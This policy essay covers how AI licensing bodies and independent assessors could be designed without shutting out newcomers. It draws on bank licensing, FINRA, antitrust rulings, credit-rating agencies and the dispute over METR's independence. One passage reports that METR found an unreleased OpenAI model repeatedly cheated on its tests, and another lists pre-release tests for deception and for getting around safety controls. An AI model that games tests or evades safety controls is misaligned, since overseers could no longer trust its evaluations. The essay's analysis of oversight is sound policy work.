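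In 2013 the regulators introduced an option they call mobilization. A new bank could get its license early, with a £50,000 cap on its total deposits, and then had up to a year to finish its systems, hire people and raise the rest of its money. The regulators also reduced the capital a new bank needed at the start. More than a dozen new banks received licenses over the next five years. Monzo, now one of the best known, got its restricted license in August 2016, and the regulators lifted the restrictions the following April.

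American regulators approved hardly any new banks over much of the same period, and interest rates were close to zero in both countries, so the British procedure probably helped. But other factors could also explain the new British banks, since Britain had few banks while America had thousands, and smartphones had just made it possible to run a bank without branches. Some of the new banks also grew faster than their controls. Monzo and Starling later paid fines of more than £20 million each for weak defenses against financial crime.

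Licensing in stages did not prevent long delays. The payments company Revolut applied in early 2021 and waited until July 2024 for a restricted license. British law requires regulators to decide within a year, even if an application is incomplete, but there is no consequence if they miss the deadline. Under the same law, the purchase of an existing bank counts as approved if they do not respond within 60 working days.

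An AI licensing body could copy the early license for banks, which caps deposits at £50,000. A new developer would meet the security criterion first, then serve a limited number of customers while it built up its audits, paperwork and compliance staff. Security would come first because a cap on customers doesn't limit what a thief can do with a stolen model, whereas the cap on deposits does limit what a bad bank can lose.

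### Conditions that open the market

So far the aim has been a license that does little harm to competition. Two law professors would use regulation to increase it. Narechania and Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and find the chip and cloud layers highly concentrated already. They argue that antitrust suits take years and fix one company's conduct at a time, so governments should borrow rules that they have long applied to railroads, utilities and telephone networks. A legislature could write three of these into a license:

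- **Nondiscrimination.** A licensed developer would have to sell access to its models on the same terms to similar customers, including customers who compete with it. In June 2025 Anthropic cut the coding startup Windsurf's direct access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI would buy it, and one of its founders said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.
- **Separation.** A company that controls something its rivals need could not also compete with them, or would have to run the two businesses apart. Congress did this to the railroads in 1906, when it barred them from hauling most goods that they had produced themselves.
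- **Interoperability.** Customers would be able to move their data, settings and software to another developer's model without rebuilding them, much as people keep their phone number when they change carriers.

Separation is the riskiest option for newcomers. Anthropic was a newcomer when Amazon and Google, which both rent out computing power and build their own models, invested billions of dollars in it. A strict rule might have prevented those investments, leaving OpenAI with one fewer serious competitor. Requiring separate accounts and banning companies from favoring their own models would be less risky for newcomers, but regulators find such rules hard to enforce.

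A nondiscrimination rule can conflict with safety, since a careful developer sometimes ought to turn a customer away. The rule needs an exception for documented safety reasons, but a developer could use that exception to refuse a rival. A tribunal would have to decide whether a refusal was really about safety. Interoperability raises the fewest problems, partly because many developers already accept API requests in OpenAI's format.

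A model developer's license also can't cover companies that make chips or rent out computing power, unless they develop models too. If the worst bottlenecks are in chips and computing power, as Narechania and Sitaraman suggest, these conditions would apply to the wrong firms. Narechania and Sitaraman wrote in 2023 that the industry's basic structure looked stable enough to regulate. That has held up fairly well for chips and clouds, but the ranking of the leading model developers has since changed.

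Utilities traditionally accepted duties to serve everyone in return for limits on entry that protected them from competitors, and licensed AI companies might ask for the same bargain. Legislators can avoid it by writing the conditions into the statute, so that no company can trade them for a favor, and by applying them only to developers with revenue above a high threshold. If officials could negotiate conditions with each applicant, the scheme would lead to the same situation Anthropic faced in June.

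## Setting up the licensing body: legal form, board and funding

Published criteria and short deadlines help a newcomer only if the people applying them have no reason to keep it out. Competitors who run a licensing body have an obvious reason, and political appointees may have their own. The body's legal form largely determines which of these conflicts of interest a drafter has to guard against.

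### Agency, SRO or private corporation

A government agency is the simplest form. Officials write the rules and grant the licenses, and no competitor votes on an application. Amodei wants an agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Australia's government chose the same form when it announced, on November 10, 2026, a new regulator to enforce safety rules on every frontier company operating there. The government has not yet set thresholds or a starting date, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's summary of the plan, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

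The drawback of a government agency is that politicians control it. The Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, because he had once worked for Anthropic. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the next director resigned in July 2026 after about three months. An official who can be removed for having worked at a company may find it hard to treat that company and its rivals alike.

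A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is an industry-funded body that shares the work of licensing with the agency that oversees it. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA, the usual model, as a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees. A new brokerage applies to FINRA, which checks its finances, staff and supervision against published standards and has 180 days to decide. A firm that FINRA rejects can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must also approve most changes to FINRA's rules.

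A private corporation with no public supervisor answers only to its members and the general law. Like any certification, its approval could become a license in practice if customers insisted on it.

An AI licensing body that developers had to join would need a new statute, because an executive order could set up only a voluntary one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can delegate to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them, but its powers concern securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees a similar body for futures brokers, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees one that writes reliability rules for the power grid, so Kahn is too narrow in describing the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit power of this kind. Congress passed a law for each of those industries.

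| | Agency | SRO under an agency | Private corporation, no supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Officials | The body, with the agency's approval | The members |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or firms through fees | Firms, through compulsory fees | Members, if they choose |
| Can it stop a developer? | Yes | Yes, if the law requires membership | No, but customers may shun firms it expels |
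| Who reviews a refusal | Courts | The agency, then courts | Nobody, unless the firm can bring a lawsuit |
| Main danger for newcomers | Political favoritism and delay | Influence of the firms that pay most | Exclusion by direct competitors |
| AI example | Australia's planned regulator | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |

### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis published his proposal on July 14, 2026, while running Google DeepMind. He gave up running Google's AI work in August and now chairs DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

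In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a standards body like FINRA, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by the industry. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "frontier-class". Any organization with such a model would count as a frontier lab, whatever its country and whether or not it published the model's weights. Models below that level would be exempt.

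At first, labs would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, signs of deception and attempts to get around safety controls. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

This scheme begins as voluntary certification and ends as a license for each model. Hassabis leaves open who would decide that the tests had been shown to work. If the body itself decided, it could turn its own certificate into a license, so that change should require an act of Congress, or at least a public decision by the supervising agency.

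His essay is also vague about the board, which would "include" independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. A board with two independent members out of twelve would meet that description. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), based partly on an interview with him, reported a stronger version in which independent members would hold a majority, and industry, government and open-source developers would have the other seats. He hoped to have the body working by the end of the year.

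The power to set the benchmark threshold matters as much as the tests. A board that included leading developers could lower the threshold just as a challenger approached it, or keep it high enough to exempt a partner from testing. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would carry prestige, which could also hurt small firms. If customers came to see the frontier label as a mark of quality, a startup exempt from the tests would have to sell without it.

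Kahn reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme, but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a clear and precise plan for making the scheme mandatory. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned whether foreign developers would submit, since their only reason to do so would be access to the American market. A Chinese laboratory that gives its weights away might not care about that access. The body would then bind American challengers more tightly than their foreign competitors.

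### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body even before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. In July the government seemed ready to supervise one. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI body under the SEC. But a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration, as Stan reported in September, and the companies went ahead alone.

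Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which summarizes reporting by The Information, gives the most detail about the plan. The Authority would write guidelines for reporting incidents, define what the companies' voluntary safety promises mean in practice, decide who is qualified to audit a developer, and support outside organizations that test models before release. The working group was still debating whether the Authority should test models itself, because some members thought CAISI lacked the resources. Stan found no account of how the Authority would enforce its rules.

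Reports conflict on whether the Authority has launched, but none of the three companies had confirmed a launch by early December 2026. They are its only known members and have published no entry terms, so a fourth developer can't tell what joining would cost, what it would have to prove, or whether it would get a vote.

The government has no role in the Authority. The White House had told the companies to reach an industry consensus before it would get involved, and some of their representatives still hope for a relationship later, according to Asianet Newsable. Officials are instead working through the accord that Trump and the companies signed in September. The signers have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.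 They will probably hire auditors before the Authority has decided who qualifies as one, and their choices could easily influence that decision.

### What industry money buys

Hassabis argues for charging the industry because large-scale testing takes expensive computing power and first-rate engineers. The people who know most about the newest models also work for the companies that build them. Taxpayers would pay little. A president would also find it harder to use a private body against a company he disliked.

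A regulator can get enough money without giving the industry control. Companies' fees pay for nearly half of the US Food and Drug Administration's budget, but Congress authorizes the fees and officials decide on the drugs. Congress also lets the SEC and the federal bank regulators pay more than ordinary government salaries. An AI agency could charge fees and pay higher salaries too. Matching the industry's knowledge would be harder because it goes out of date quickly, but the agency could borrow engineers from developers for a year or two and keep them out of decisions about their employers and their employers' rivals.

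Critics of FINRA mostly complain that it is too gentle with large firms. Kahn cites Senator Elizabeth Warren, who says FINRA favors the brokerages that pay its bills, and Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, who says some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labeled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises lawyers in securities cases, and its clients sue brokers, so it has an interest in finding lax enforcement.

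Lenient enforcement can also harm competition. If a large firm can treat fines as a running cost while a small one has to comply or close, the same rules cost the small firm more.

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), is a more direct warning. It regulated the dealers who traded on the Nasdaq stock market, and those dealers had considerable influence over it. Dealers then quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks almost never quoted an odd eighth, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Soon after newspapers reported this, dealers in several of the biggest stocks began quoting odd eighths.

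In 1996 the SEC concluded that the NASD had failed to police its members and had been inconsistent in admitting new firms. The NASD then separated its regulatory staff from the market it ran and gave public members a majority on its board. Although the SEC had supervised the NASD for decades, it was two finance professors who spotted the suspicious pattern in dealers' quotes.

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single member can easily dominate it. An AI body would lack this protection because it might have only four members.

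Others object to self-regulation itself. David Robinson, a former safety leader at OpenAI, said in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) that the accord with the White House is "no substitute for hard law". Amodei compares outside evaluators to bank examiners, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that examiners have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right about safety. For competition, the lack of government power is partly an advantage, because a body that can't punish anyone also can't shut anyone out, at least until its approval becomes commercially necessary.

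### What American courts allow

American antitrust law applies to private standards bodies, and *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows how a few people can misuse one. The society's boiler safety code was law in most states. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel, a small rival, sold a version with a time delay, and in 1971 it won over an important customer.

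One of McDonnell & Miller's officials was vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted that part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking the society about time delays. The chairman then wrote the society's reply, which implied that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to turn customers against Hydrolevel.

The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it, because the two men had acted with its apparent authority. An independent board would not have stopped them, since the question never reached the board. The equivalent in AI would be an engineer on loan from Google answering a startup's customer who asks whether a new safety method meets the Authority's standard.

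A body that a state creates has to meet a further test. North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of them practicing dentists elected by other dentists. When people without dental licenses began whitening teeth in shopping malls for less than dentists charged, dentists complained, mostly about the prices. The board sent at least 47 letters telling these providers and their suppliers to stop, and the providers left the market.

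In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected the board's argument that antitrust law didn't apply to it because it was part of the state. A board controlled by active market participants has immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, must be able to veto or change them, and must not compete in the market. If California or New York handed AI licensing to a board of developers, having an official receive its annual report would not be enough to count as active supervision.

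Federal law has reached a similar result by other means. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its members to cut their private wires to a Texas securities dealer, without giving him a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied, partly because the SEC had no power to review what the exchange had done. Congress later gave the SEC that power.

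More recent cases concern the Constitution's limits on giving government power to private bodies. FINRA had moved to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage it accused of misusing customers' money, through a fast procedure in which the expulsion would take effect before the SEC reviewed it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that Alpine would probably win its claim that this was unconstitutional. The preliminary ruling barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time to ask for review had run out, but let FINRA continue its proceedings.

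The licensing body's rules need the same supervision as its expulsions. In 2022 another appeals court struck down a federal law that let a private body write the safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could reject the rules but not change them. Within weeks, Congress rewrote the law to let the Commission change them. A statute for an AI body should therefore let the supervising agency amend the body's rules as well as veto them.

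### What European courts allow

The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled several times on organizations that both compete in a market and decide who else may enter it. The main cases come from sport.

Greek law required anyone holding a motorcycle race to get consent from the national motorcycling federation, which ran its own races and sold sponsorship for them. A nonprofit club called MOTOE applied in 2000 and never got permission. In 2008 the European Court of Justice held that a country could not give the federation this power without limits on its use and a way to review its decisions. MOTOE did not have to prove that the federation had refused it for a selfish reason.

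The International Skating Union had no such law behind it, but it could ban skaters, for life in the most serious cases, if they raced in events it had not authorized. Few would take that risk, because the union also ran the Olympic qualifiers. Two Dutch speed skaters complained to the European Commission in 2014, after a Korean company tried to organize a new event. In December 2023 the Court upheld the Commission's finding that the rules broke competition law.

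On the same day, it ruled on the European Super League, a football competition that twelve leading clubs had announced in 2021. FIFA and UEFA, which run world and European football, had threatened to shut out the clubs and their players. The Court held that they could require prior approval for new competitions only if their criteria and procedures were transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate. It did not say they had to approve the Super League.

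The sports cases matter for the Standards Authority because the skating and football bodies were private associations that had power only because everyone important in the sport already belonged. If European customers began to insist on the Authority's approval, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might have to show that it admits rivals on published, objective terms, even though no government gave it any power. That is a reason to write the terms before the first application arrives.

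### Board seats

A majority of independent members protects newcomers less than it seems to. Suppose a board has eleven seats: three for incumbents, one for a challenger, one for open-source developers and six for independent members. A motion needs six votes to pass. If the incumbents vote together to refuse a newcomer, they need only three of the other eight votes. If they have to sit out decisions about individual firms, a refusal needs six of those eight votes.

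Barring board members from decisions about their own company's rivals does more than adding another independent seat. In light of *Hydrolevel*, the same rule should cover committee members and borrowed staff, and every written interpretation of a standard should name the people who wrote it.

Industry seats also need to be divided by firm size, or the largest firms will fill them all. FINRA reserves some of its industry seats for small and mid-sized firms, which elect their own representatives. An AI body could reserve seats for developers just below and just above its licensing threshold, including at least one that publishes its model weights.

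Independence is harder to define in AI than in finance, because the best-qualified people have usually worked for a developer or advised one. Asianet Newsable lists Paul Christiano among the reported candidates for scientific adviser to the Authority. He already advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. He may be an excellent choice, but if appointed he would have ties to the government's testers, one of the tested companies and the body writing the standards. The rules could bar independent board members from holding shares in any developer or taking money from one, and require them to wait two or three years after leaving a developer before joining the board. The supervising agency should appoint them, since a board that picks its own independent members will tend to pick people who agree with it.

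After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee auditors. It is a private nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appoints all five board members, and only two may be accountants. The accounting firms it inspects have no vote in choosing them. This model combines flexible hiring with public control. It seems a better starting point for an AI body than FINRA because so few developers would share any industry seats.

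### Who writes the first tests

Hassabis would have the body develop its first tests in consultation with the frontier labs, and later replace those tests with ones the labs haven't seen. Consulting the labs makes sense because they know best how their models fail. But companies that help write a test can prepare for it for months, while a newcomer sees it for the first time on the day it applies. The test will also probably suit the safety methods those companies already use.

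An open process would share that advantage more widely. In June, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academics and civil society to help write a risk-management standard for frontier AI. ANSI, which accredits American standards groups, generally doesn't allow any one interest group more than a third of the votes on a safety standard.

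Open membership lets an industry pack the vote. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a widely used fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and paid for them to attend its annual meeting, where members rejected the plastic pipes by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that this conduct was not immune from antitrust law.

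Consensus standards also often take years, while Robinson counts the time between model generations in weeks. It would be better for government testers to write the first round of tests for dangerous abilities, with advice from any developer that wants to give it. All developers should get the practice materials on the same day. Each test should lapse after six months unless the agency renews it, so that early tests don't become permanent just because nobody found time to replace them.

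### Voluntary funding or a levy

Voluntary funding gives each contributor leverage over the body. If the Authority were funded only by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, at $40 million a year each, any one of them could withdraw and cut its budget by a third.

The Public Oversight Board was supposed to oversee American auditors, and the accounting profession funded it. In 2000 the board planned to review whether the big firms were breaking rules on their independence from clients, and a committee of the accountants' trade association refused to pay for the work. The board voted to dissolve itself in January 2002, as the Enron scandal grew. Congress funded its replacement through a compulsory fee on public companies, and the SEC approves its budget.

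A compulsory levy needs a formula. Take the earlier example of three incumbents that each spend $10 billion a year on AI and three newcomers that each spend $240 million, and suppose the body needs $120 million a year:

| Funding rule | Each incumbent pays | Each newcomer pays | Newcomer's payment as a share of its AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three founders share the cost | $40 million | Nothing | 0% |
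| Equal shares | $20 million | $20 million | 8.3% |
| In proportion to AI spending | $39.1 million | $0.9 million | 0.4% |

Equal shares would be a serious barrier to entry. The proportional levy is fair to newcomers, but the incumbents pay 98 percent of the budget, almost as much as if they funded the body themselves. They can't withhold the money, though, as long as the agency sets the rate and collects it. If the body set its own levy, its board could run up costs that only the incumbents could easily bear. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a levy on phone companies that a private corporation helps to calculate, because the Federal Communications Commission made the final decisions.

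### Separating representation from regulation

A trade association is supposed to promote its members' interests, which makes it a bad judge of who should become a member. In England and Wales, the Law Society used to represent solicitors, regulate them and handle complaints about them. A government-commissioned review by Sir David Clementi in 2004 recommended separating these jobs, and Parliament did so in the Legal Services Act 2007.

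The Law Society still represents solicitors, but the Solicitors Regulation Authority decides who may practice. The Bar Council and the Bar Standards Board split these roles in the same way for barristers. The Legal Services Board oversees all four bodies and must have a non-lawyer majority and a non-lawyer chair. It approves lawyers' annual fees, and the Legal Services Act 2007 limits what the money can be spent on.

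The separation was incomplete, because the Law Society and Bar Council remained the regulators on paper and had to delegate the work. In 2013 the Legal Services Board found that the Bar Council had improperly influenced the Bar Standards Board over a rule about which clients barristers must accept. Without that supervisor, the influence might never have been discovered.

The leading AI companies already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* describes early work on sharing safety expertise and a research fund of more than $10 million. Companies can reasonably do this together, but a body that licenses their rivals should not grow out of the Forum or share its directors, staff or budget. The law should also bar the licensing body from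 lobbying on how many developers there should be or who must hold a license.

### Public review of every exclusion

Any refusal, suspension or expulsion should go to a public authority that can look at the facts again and reverse it. *Alpine* suggests that an American court will probably require this for expulsions, and the European rulings also support such review. Review is in the body's own interest too, because under *Silver* an exclusion that nobody can review is more exposed to an antitrust suit.

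Delaying an expulsion until the review is over protects a firm that already has a license, as when Alpine could keep trading. A startup that has been refused its first license stays shut out during the review, and SEC reviews of FINRA's decisions can take more than a year. A newcomer spending $20 million a month would spend $240 million in a year, most of the $300 million it had raised in the earlier example. A review system without deadlines would therefore favor incumbents even if all its decisions were fair.

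The 30-day limit on appeals proposed earlier would deal with most of this, if the agency took over the tribunal's role and could grant the license itself. For an expulsion, the body could present evidence to the agency and ask it to suspend a dangerous developer at once for a fixed time, so that a public official made the decision. A firm can also lose out through endless questions, unanswered letters or an unfavorable interpretation, as Hydrolevel did when it lost its customers without being formally excluded. The right to review should therefore cover any act with the same effect as a refusal.

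## Licensing the independent assessors

A law that doesn't require developers to hold a license can still shut them out by requiring them to hire a licensed assessor. The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor that the government licenses to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. A developer that no IVO would take on could owe up to $1 million a day, even if its models were safe.

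### What the FRONTIER Act asks of an assessor

An applicant for an IVO license would send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan. The plan would describe the applicant's tests, how it would recommend fixes and check that developers made them, how it would keep its methods current, and which staff and subcontractors would do the work.

Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry, and that "every element" of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill treats a level as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

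Officials would struggle to apply that second test consistently. An assessor can't ensure a result, because the developer decides whether to make the fixes. There is also no agreed way to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of mass death, so two honest officials could disagree about the same plan. The bill sets no deadline for deciding on an application, so an Under Secretary who preferred two familiar assessors to five could simply never finish reviewing the other three. It would be fairer to give applicants a model with planted dangers and license those that found a stated share of them.

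The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of an independent verification organization (IVO) if its plan was misleading, if it materially departed from the plan, if it lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete or if it broke its other duties. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the license if a model the IVO had verified fell short, unless the IVO had found the problem and the developer had ignored an adequate fix. This gives IVOs a reason to report every weakness they can think of. But the bill gives the clients of an IVO that loses its license no time to find another, so they could be in violation the next day. A six-month grace period would solve this.

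Each IVO would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to hide a bad report. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. It couldn't block a release itself, so its power over a developer would come mainly from its reports and its freedom to turn the developer away.

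The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement", evidently so that developers would not be required to buy a service nobody sold. But a single IVO with room for one client would start that year for every developer the duty covers. A company that reached the threshold later would have only 90 days to hire an IVO that still had capacity.

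### How many developers the assessors could serve

Today's assessors are few and small. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of groups, mostly nonprofits, such as Apollo Research, Transluce and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR, the best known, tests how long and complex a task AI agents can complete on their own. It raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). But Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it has struggled to hire enough researchers. More money alone won't quickly fix that shortage of researchers.

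Suppose five developers need an IVO and each assessment takes a full-time team of 20 specialists. Three IVOs employ 30 specialists each. Each can staff one team, with ten people left over, so two developers have no assessor. The bill lets IVOs subcontract, so they could pool their spare staff to form a fourth team.

| Licensed assessors | Specialists | Developers served, each IVO working alone | Developers served with subcontracting |
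|---|---|---|---|
| Three IVOs of 30 | 90 | 3 | 4 |
| One of them loses its license | 60 | 2 | 3 |
| Four IVOs of 30 | 120 | 4 | 6 |
| Eight IVOs of 15 | 120 | 0 | 6 |

Eight small IVOs could not serve any developer unless they worked together, so the number of licenses is a poor measure of capacity. Capacity also depends heavily on the size of the team each assessment needs. If ten specialists were enough, the original three IVOs could serve nine developers. The Under Secretary would write the minimum requirements for assessments, and so would largely decide whether there was a shortage.

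Other requirements would increase demand for the same people. The next tier of developers needs yearly audits by auditors who have access to experts in frontier-model safety, though these auditors need not be licensed. The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments at any time.

In a shortage of assessors, the richest developers would get them. A developer facing a penalty of $1 million a day would rationally pay up to $365 million a year to avoid it. That is about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its August rate, but 22 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the bill's threshold of $5 billion in three years. An incumbent could also sign long contracts with two assessors and leave none for a challenger. The law should ban exclusive contracts and limit how much of an IVO's staff one developer can reserve.

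### What happened with credit ratings

American credit rating agencies show how hard it is to open a market for assessors after officials have closed it. Regulators were relying on ratings by 1936, when the Comptroller of the Currency barred banks from holding bonds below investment grade (Carrier Management, 2013). In 1975 the SEC let brokers hold less capital against bonds that a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" had rated highly.

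The SEC didn't define that term. Its staff recognized agencies by letter, case by case, and added only four over the next 25 years. Mergers absorbed all four, leaving Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. An unrecognized agency could still publish ratings, but they didn't count under the capital rules, so many customers had little reason to pay for them.

In 2006 Congress replaced the letters with an application and written criteria. The SEC must register an agency that meets the requirements unless, for example, it finds that the agency lacks the money or management to do the work with integrity. Most applicants must also submit statements from at least ten large investors that have used their ratings for three years, so a newcomer has to attract customers without the registered status that customers want.

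| Share held by the three largest agencies | 2007 | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outstanding ratings | 98.8% | 96.5% | 94.15% |
| Revenue of registered agencies | Not reported here | 94.7% | 91.9% |

The 2023 figures come from an SEC staff report (2025). The SEC published a newer edition in April 2026, according to its list of *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*. Ten credit rating agencies were registered at the end of 2024, and no new ones applied that year.

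The reform did more for competition than the table suggests, because government bonds make up about three-quarters of all ratings and the big three rate nearly all of them. Without government bonds, their share falls to about 79 percent. A.M. Best has the most ratings of insurance companies, and in 2023 KBRA, one of the newer agencies, rated every issue of one common type of bond backed by commercial mortgages. But the SEC's method may make small agencies look larger than they are. Open Banker objects that an agency rating every bond of one company counts as much as one rating the same number of bonds from many companies.

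Some of the newcomers' growth is less welcome. Insurers can hold less capital against highly rated investments, and they increasingly use private ratings, which the agency shows only to the issuer or chosen investors. *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (SFA, 2025) reports that private ratings made up 42 percent of the securities filings that insurance regulators reviewed in 2024, up from 25 percent a year earlier. Small and mid-sized agencies issue more than 80 percent of private ratings. The Bank for International Settlements has warned that ratings of private loans may be "systemically" inflated, according to an October 2025 Financial Times headline in a set of articles that the EU's securities regulator released (ESMA, 2026).

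These figures don't prove that borrowers shop for leniency, because small agencies may be better at rating unusual loans. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) provides better evidence. As Fitch gained market share, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. Bond issuers usually choose and pay the agency that rates them, as developers would choose their IVO.

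### Shopping for a lenient assessor

Developers could gain from shopping around even if every assessor were honest. Suppose each assessor has a 10 percent chance of missing a serious flaw in a developer's safety plan. If the developer can consult three assessors before choosing one, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is 27 percent. With six assessors, it is 47 percent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would receive every finished report, but a developer could still discuss its plan with six IVOs before hiring one.

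Assessors also have a reason to please clients. The SEC bars a credit rating agency from rating a client that provided 10 percent or more of its revenue in the previous year. In March 2026 it refused a one-time exemption to Egan-Jones, a small agency. Egan-Jones said in a press release that small firms naturally have more concentrated business (Egan-Jones 2026). The rule could not work for frontier AI, because an IVO that served all five developers and nobody else would get at least a fifth of its income from one of them.

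### The dispute over METR

When Dario Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, he named METR as an example. Critics immediately questioned METR's independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI foundation's board. An Anthropic employee had also just left to join METR. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the established evaluators were too close to the companies.

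METR replied that it takes no money from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. METR says on its website that it also can't accept donations from those companies' employees, though it uses a large amount of free access to their models. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a frontier lab are well suited to evaluating models.

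Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has.

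In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, many of which depend on donors from the effective altruism movement. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he finds that the employment check in the Forum's independence standard overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may also go easy on a company because it wants access to the company's next model.

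None of this shows that METR has softened a finding. It has published unflattering ones, including that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on its tests. But for its first Frontier Risk Report, METR let the participating companies approve which non-public evidence appeared. Its need for access to the companies makes it more vulnerable to pressure than its funding does. A dispute over access has already arisen at OpenAI, which fired three employees in October. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

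The FRONTIER Act would deal with part of this problem. IVOs would have a legal right to the developer's records, staff and systems, and would send their full reports straight to the government. But the developer would still choose its IVO, so an assessor that no longer worried about losing access could still worry about losing the next contract.

If officials read the bill's requirement of "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" strictly, it might exclude METR and most other groups that know how to test frontier models, leaving the work to large consulting firms. Anthropic has hired one such firm, Accenture, as an evaluator, and the two also have a joint business group that helps companies adopt Claude. That is a more direct commercial tie than any that critics have found at METR. Rules for individual assessors would exclude fewer capable organizations. Assessors could follow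 the rules on shares and waiting periods suggested for independent board members, except that the wait would apply only to their former employer's models. They should also report job offers at once and wait a year before joining a company they have assessed.

### Keeping the queue short

The easiest remedy is to delay the duty until several licensed IVOs together have room for every covered developer plus at least one more. The Under Secretary could also license specialists in one kind of danger, such as biological weapons. The SEC similarly registers rating agencies in separate categories, which let A.M. Best concentrate on insurance.

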